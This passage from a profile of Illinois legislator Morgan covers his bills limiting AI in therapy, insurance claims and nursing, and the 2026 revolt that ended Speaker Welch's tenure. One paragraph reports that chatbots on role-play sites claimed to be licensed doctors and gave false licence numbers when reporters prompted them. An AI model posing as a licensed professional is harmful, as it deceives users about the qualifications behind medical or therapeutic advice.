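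The law's reach is also unclear. Therapy and companionship were the top use of generative AI in an April 2025 Harvard Business Review study cited by Taft, and much of that use involves general-purpose chatbots that nobody sells as therapy. A company that runs one can argue that it does not offer therapy and that users choose to discuss their problems. But the act's definition covers any service provided to "improve" mental health, which could describe a long, sympathetic conversation about anxiety. The act also lists emotional support and empathy as forms of therapeutic communication, but only in a clinical or professional setting, and it uses that term to restrict licensed therapists. The safer reading is probably that the law covers products that companies design or market as therapy, but this will remain uncertain until IDFPR or a court decides a case.

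Popular Science made the related objection that people will keep asking chatbots for help whatever the law says. This is legal, because the act penalises the provider, not the user. The social workers had entered the debate with the complaint that people believed they were talking to a qualified therapist, and a ban on advertising could still protect people from that mistake. It does much less for people who know they are talking to a machine and prefer it.

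Enforcement relies on complaints from the public, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. The maximum penalty is hard to judge because the act does not define what counts as a single violation. A company that gave unlawful therapy to 1,000 Illinois residents could face a penalty of up to $10,000 if its product counted as one violation, or up to $10 million if each user did. IDFPR does not appear to have announced any penalty by late 2026. The law has still had some effect. The company behind the therapy chatbot Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clearer rules.

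Pennsylvania has been more active. In February 2026 a state task force began looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, and in May the state sued Character.AI, a role-playing site. Reporters from Spotlight PA then tested other popular companion and role-playing chatbots. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five sites claimed to be licensed doctors and gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The reporters had chosen or created doctor characters, so the test does not show how often ordinary users meet such claims. It does suggest that investigators who look for violations can find them quickly, while a complaint-based system depends on users realising that something is wrong.

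### Insurance, nursing and research

Morgan's other AI bills follow the same principle as the therapy law: a qualified person should make the decision and be responsible for it. None of them has become law.

Morgan filed House Bill 35, on health insurance, in December 2024, before the therapy bill. It would let insurers use AI to help assess claims but bar them from denying, reducing or ending coverage solely because of its output. A person with the authority to overrule the system would have to review the decision "meaningfully". For medical decisions covered by the state's managed-care law, the reviewer would have to be the kind of clinical peer that law already requires. The Department of Insurance could demand information about the systems, including those bought from other companies, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Use in Health Insurance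 Act*.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on the word "meaningfully". If the bill required only human review, an insurer could comply by having an employee approve hundreds of denials a day without reading them. The bill tries to prevent this but leaves the details of the review to rules the department would write later.

House Bill 35 met far more opposition than the therapy bill. The Insurance Committee approved it 11–6, and the full House passed it 79–35 on 9 April 2025, two days after passing the therapy bill unanimously. Senator Laura Fine, who had also carried the rate-review bill, took up House Bill 35 in the Senate and filed an amendment, but the bill never got out of committee. It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 2 June, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 35* (2025), and was still there in April 2026. House Bill 35 probably met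 more resistance partly because it would have placed new duties on an established industry, whereas the therapy bill had the support of an established profession.

In 2026 Morgan sent two more bills through the Healthcare AI Subcommittee, a part of the Health Care Licenses Committee that he also chairs. Members can examine AI bills there before the full committee votes on them.

House Bill 4804 would limit AI in registered nurses' work much as the 2025 law did in therapists' work. AI could not assess patients, make nursing diagnoses or write care plans. It could score a patient's risk of getting worse, or recommend a discharge, only if a nurse reviewed and approved the result. Patients would have to consent before a nurse used AI to record or summarise an encounter, and employers could not punish nurses for refusing to use a system they thought unsafe.

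The nursing bill goes further than the therapy law in regulating employers. Hospitals would have to keep records of how they tested each system for accuracy and bias, train nurses in its known failures, and show them the main factors behind its recommendations. Each day of non-compliance would count as a separate offence, which the therapy law leaves open. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would also require nurses to document why they accepted or rejected "any output" from AI. That could add a lot of paperwork on a ward where software updates risk scores all day.

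House Bill 5003 would loosen the 2025 law only for research. The law has no exemption for clinical trials, so a university hospital that tests a therapy chatbot on patients risks breaking it. The bill would let academic medical centres run such studies if an ethics board approved them and the researchers tested the system for safety first. The system would need real-time monitoring for crises, and a licensed professional would have to be available to step in. The centres could not advertise the treatment as routine care. They would have to register each study with IDFPR, which would report to the legislature by July 2029. The exemption would expire on 1 January 2030.

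The bill's findings support part of the case against the ban by stating that research could expand access to treatment "for underserved populations". This fits Morgan's description of the 2025 law, after Pritzker signed it, as a way "to pause the unchecked expansion of AI in mental healthcare". But the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026) would allow AI only to supplement the services of licensed professionals, not replace them. Researchers therefore could not test a chatbot on its own with people who have no therapist, for whom the access argument is strongest.

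The nursing bill reached the subcommittee on 24 February 2026 and the research bill on 16 March. The full committee cancelled a hearing planned for 27 March, and both bills returned to the Rules Committee that day, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4804* (2026) and its list of Morgan's bills. Morgan chairs both the committee and the subcommittee, so the bills probably stalled because he lacked agreement on the text. Both were still in the Rules Committee in mid-April, and they will die when the 104th General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive them.

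## House leadership and the 2026 contest for speaker

The speaker of the Illinois House appoints the majority party's other leaders and, in practice, controls the Rules Committee. The members elect a speaker at the start of each General Assembly, and a candidate needs 60 of the 118 votes. Because the Democrats have a large majority, their caucus (all the Democratic members) effectively chooses the speaker in private beforehand. A large enough minority of the caucus can still block a candidate by refusing to vote for that person on the floor. Morgan has twice joined such a minority.

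### The break with Madigan

Michael Madigan was speaker in November 2020 and had held the post for all but two years since 1983, according to The Illinoize's *Welch Marks Five Years as Speaker*. That summer ComEd, northern Illinois's electricity company, had admitted arranging jobs and contracts for Madigan's associates to influence him. In November federal prosecutors indicted four people over the scheme, including one of Madigan's closest confidants. They had not yet charged Madigan, who denied any wrongdoing. By the end of the month Morgan and 18 other House Democrats had said they would not vote for him again.

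The Democrats had just won 73 seats, so Madigan could lose up to 13 of their votes and still reach the 60 he needed. The 19 Democrats who had refused to support him left him with at most 54, and in the caucus's first round of voting, on 10 January 2021, he received 51. He suspended his campaign the next day, according to Ballotpedia's *Illinois House of Representatives elections, 2020*, but said he had not withdrawn and invited the caucus to find someone else who could get 60 votes.

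The caucus chose Emanuel "Chris" Welch of Hillside, in Chicago's western suburbs. Women's groups had been pressing for a female speaker, but the last two women in the race, Ann Williams and Stephanie Kifowit, dropped out during a private meeting on 12 January. Welch then received 50 votes to Jay Hoffman's 15, NPR Illinois reported. The House elected him the following day, making him the state's first Black speaker. The published totals do not show which candidate Morgan supported.

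The rebels had removed Madigan, who later went to prison, but his successor, Welch, had been one of his favourites, according to *Kam Buckner’s concrete plans for House speaker* (Miller, 2026). Some Democrats also resented how rushed the choice had been, and that resentment resurfaced in 2026.

### Floor whip under Welch

Although Morgan had opposed Madigan, he joined the next speaker's leadership team. By 2025 he was one of three members with the combined title of Assistant Majority Leader and Floor Whip, alongside Katie Stuart and Edgar Gonzalez Jr., according to the Illinois House of Representatives' *104th House Officers* (2025). A floor whip traditionally finds out how colleagues intend to vote, tells them what the leadership wants, and makes sure a bill's supporters are present for the vote.

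Besides Welch, 19 of the 78 House Democrats, or about one in four, held leadership titles. Ten were assistant majority leaders without the whip's role. They included Hoffman and Williams, who had run for speaker in 2021, so Welch seems to have used the posts partly to keep former rivals on his side.

Welch also relied on his lieutenants to negotiate difficult bills. The Illinoize contrasts Madigan's top-down control with Welch's "much more outsourced caucus", in which senior members led private working groups. Morgan led the firearms group, which produced the assault weapons ban. Leading it and chairing a committee probably gave him more influence over legislation than the title of whip did.

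### The 2026 district election

Morgan said in July 2025 that he would seek re-election. In August Jamie Moorhead, a real estate lawyer and member of Lake Forest's plan commission, announced a campaign against him. Moorhead called himself a moderate Republican, promised tax relief and fiscal stability, and said he wanted to bring together moderates from both parties, according to The Record North Shore's *Republican candidate enters race against Democratic incumbent*. He needed at least 500 signatures by 3 November 2025 to get on the ballot.

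Morgan does not appear to have secured the speakership. After the March 2026 primary, Ballotpedia listed him as the only candidate for the general election, though it warned that the list might be incomplete. He evidently won a fifth term on 3 November, since press counts of the votes available in January's election for speaker include him.

Democrats did well across the state and gained at least four House seats, with several close races still undecided two days after the election. They expected to have about 84 members when the new General Assembly met in January. Despite these gains, Welch's caucus turned against him the day after the election.

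### The revolt against Welch

The revolt grew out of the case of Harry Benton, a House Democrat facing allegations of sexual harassment. On 1 July 2026 Welch announced that the legislative inspector general had finished an inquiry and found "clear patterns" of unethical conduct. Welch, who had already removed Benton from the caucus, now told him to resign or face expulsion from the House, according to Miller (2026), in *Speaker Welch*. Local party officials appointed Jessica Dixon Heitman to Benton's seat, and she also replaced him on the November ballot.

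By then Welch's own conduct was under scrutiny. He said he had immediately passed the reports to the House's ethics officer. But NBC Chicago, quoted by Miller (2026) in *Newly appointed state representative and Pritzker both have advice for Speaker Welch*, asked why he had taken three years to call for Benton's removal and why he had reacted with heart emojis to social media posts by a former member of Benton's staff. Governor JB Pritzker said Welch had a duty to be completely transparent with the public and his own members.

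Accounts of the delay differ. *Welch won't run for Illinois speaker as 26 Democrats call for a new leader* (Reed, 2026) reported criticism that Welch had failed to act on complaints for three months, rather than three years. The two figures may refer to different stages, because Representative Mary Beth Canty, who chairs the House Democratic Women's Caucus, criticised his handling of the matter in both 2023 and 2026.

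On 4 November, 26 Democrats issued a short statement saying that the caucus needed new leadership and that they looked forward to "a robust race" for speaker. Morgan signed it, along with 23 other sitting members and two who had just won their first elections. Miller (2026) lists all the signatories in *26 House Democrats sign letter demanding new House Speaker*. They included Heitman, who got her seat because Benton left, and the members for seven of the eight districts numbered 54 to 61, in the suburbs north and north-west of Chicago, so most of Morgan's neighbours in the House signed too.

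The signers named no successor and no common complaint, writing that they had each decided "for our own reasons". Miller (2026), in *House Democrats air grievances about Welch*, collects some of those reasons:

- Canty said the Benton case had destroyed her confidence in Welch's judgement. She had discussed it with him over the summer and concluded that the problems were solvable, but not by him.
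- Kelly Cassidy of Chicago spoke of falling morale among the staff. She also wanted the open contest that members had missed in 2021, when they were "locked in a basement screaming at each other for a week".
- Larry Walsh Jr. of Elwood complained that the caucus was disorganised and objected to Welch's rule that a bill needed 60 supporters before it could move forward.

Welch had removed Fred Crespo from the caucus and taken away his committee roles in 2025 because Crespo had worked on his own budget proposal, but Crespo told Reed that he wanted a new leader because of the harassment case. Miller's round-up does not quote Morgan, and his signature alone does not show which of these complaints he shared.

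Three other signers held posts on Welch's team: Stuart, Assistant Majority Leader Eva-Dina Delgado, and Deputy Majority Leader Lisa Hernandez, who chairs the Democratic Party of Illinois. Two of the three floor whips, who were supposed to help Welch secure votes, had therefore turned against him. They were taking a risk, since Welch could have replaced them if he had remained speaker.

He had little chance of doing so. A speaker needs 60 votes, so a candidate relying on the 84 Democrats can lose no more than 24 of them. The 26 refusals would have left Welch with 58, and Republicans were likely to vote against any Democrat. The larger majority had made a revolt harder than in 2021, when 14 defectors would have been enough to stop Madigan, but the rebels still had enough votes.

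Welch withdrew on the evening of 5 November. He said in a statement that he served "at the pleasure of the caucus" and noted that the Democratic majority had grown in every election under his leadership (Miller, 2026, *Speaker Welch bows to reality, won’t run for another term*). Canty, Cassidy, Walsh and Tracy Katz Muhl, who had organised the first letter, then sent another. Morgan was not one of the four. They asked for a deliberate process and warned Welch's operation not to influence the choice of his successor, according to *Some thoughts on the next Illinois House Speaker* (Miller, 2026).

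### The 60-vote rule and the working groups

Much of the argument since then has been about how the next speaker should run the House. Under Welch's 60-vote rule, a sponsor had to show that a bill had enough support to pass before it could reach the floor. Walsh described a stricter test, in which all 60 supporters had to be Democrats. Under that version, the House would never vote on a bill backed by 57 Democrats and five Republicans, even though 62 votes would be enough to pass it.

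A rule like this saves floor time and spares members from taking a stand on controversial bills that would fail anyway. It also lets any large enough group of members block a bill in private. If all 60 supporters must be Democrats, 19 opponents could stop a bill in a caucus of 78, but it would take 25 in a caucus of 84. Walsh said the rule would become tougher with more Democrats, though by this arithmetic it would become easier to meet. Perhaps he meant that a sponsor would have more people to persuade.

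For years the House Black Caucus has had enough votes to block a bill if its members stuck together. Miller expects it to have 24 members in January, which by the same calculation would leave it one vote short in a Democratic caucus of 84. He thinks the 26 signers, including Morgan, are the only group that looks big and united enough to block a candidate to succeed Welch as speaker. So far, the signers have agreed only on whom they do not want.

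Critics say that working groups negotiate in private, rarely involve the Senate or the governor's office, and often reveal a finished bill too late for the other chamber to contribute. Miller says they have "gotten way out of hand". For example, Welch gave Representative Kam Buckner a leading part in negotiations on a stadium for the Chicago Bears and on public transport, but the Senate refused to vote on the stadium bill, and both the Senate and Pritzker rejected Buckner's proposed funding sources for transport.

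Morgan's experience is more favourable to the system, since his firearms group's bill became law. His bill on AI in health insurance went through a House committee but stalled in the Senate, so open committee hearings don't guarantee success there either. The stronger argument for committees is that they let the public and other legislators see a bill, and object to it, before its sponsors have settled the details.

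### The race to succeed Welch

Buckner, a Chicago Democrat, was openly running for speaker by late November. He was already one of Welch's senior officers as speaker pro tempore, and Welch had told Miller months earlier that Buckner was among his favourites to succeed him. Miller at first counted this against Buckner, because Madigan had favoured Welch in much the same way. Miller changed his view after reading Buckner's 15-point plan, but did not endorse him.

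Buckner would abolish the 60-vote rule. Bills would still not be guaranteed a vote, but the speaker would have to explain why a bill could not advance and suggest a way forward if there was one. Buckner objects to leaders letting a sponsor spend weeks gathering votes for a bill they have already decided to stop. He would also create a procedure for removing members from the caucus, which might have protected Crespo. Staff would have independent channels for reporting complaints against legislators.

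Buckner's plan would move negotiations from working groups back to the standing committees and give subcommittees explicit authority to hold hearings and recommend action on bills. Morgan could gain as chair of the Health Care Licenses Committee and its AI subcommittee, but he could no longer rely as much on leading a working group. Buckner also wants to give deputy majority leaders defined assignments with real authority, which suggests that some current titles carry little authority. That change would not directly affect Morgan, who ranks one step lower.

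Canty is another possible candidate. Pearson and Gorner (2026) also note in *Arlington Heights’ Canty among names floated for new Illinois House speaker* that women led the movements that drove out both Madigan and Welch. Illinois has never had a female speaker, and at least 52 of the 83 or 84 Democrats in the next House will be women. Katz Muhl has said she thinks especially of women when she considers the caucus's senior leaders. Natalie Manley, another signer, said character and the ability to work with every member mattered more to her than gender.

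The contest was still open at the end of November. Members have more time to choose a speaker than in 2021, when Welch was elected two days after Madigan suspended his campaign. The new House is due to meet on 13 January 2027, almost ten weeks after Welch withdrew.

Morgan does not appear to have announced a bid for speaker, backed a candidate or declared a run for any other office.
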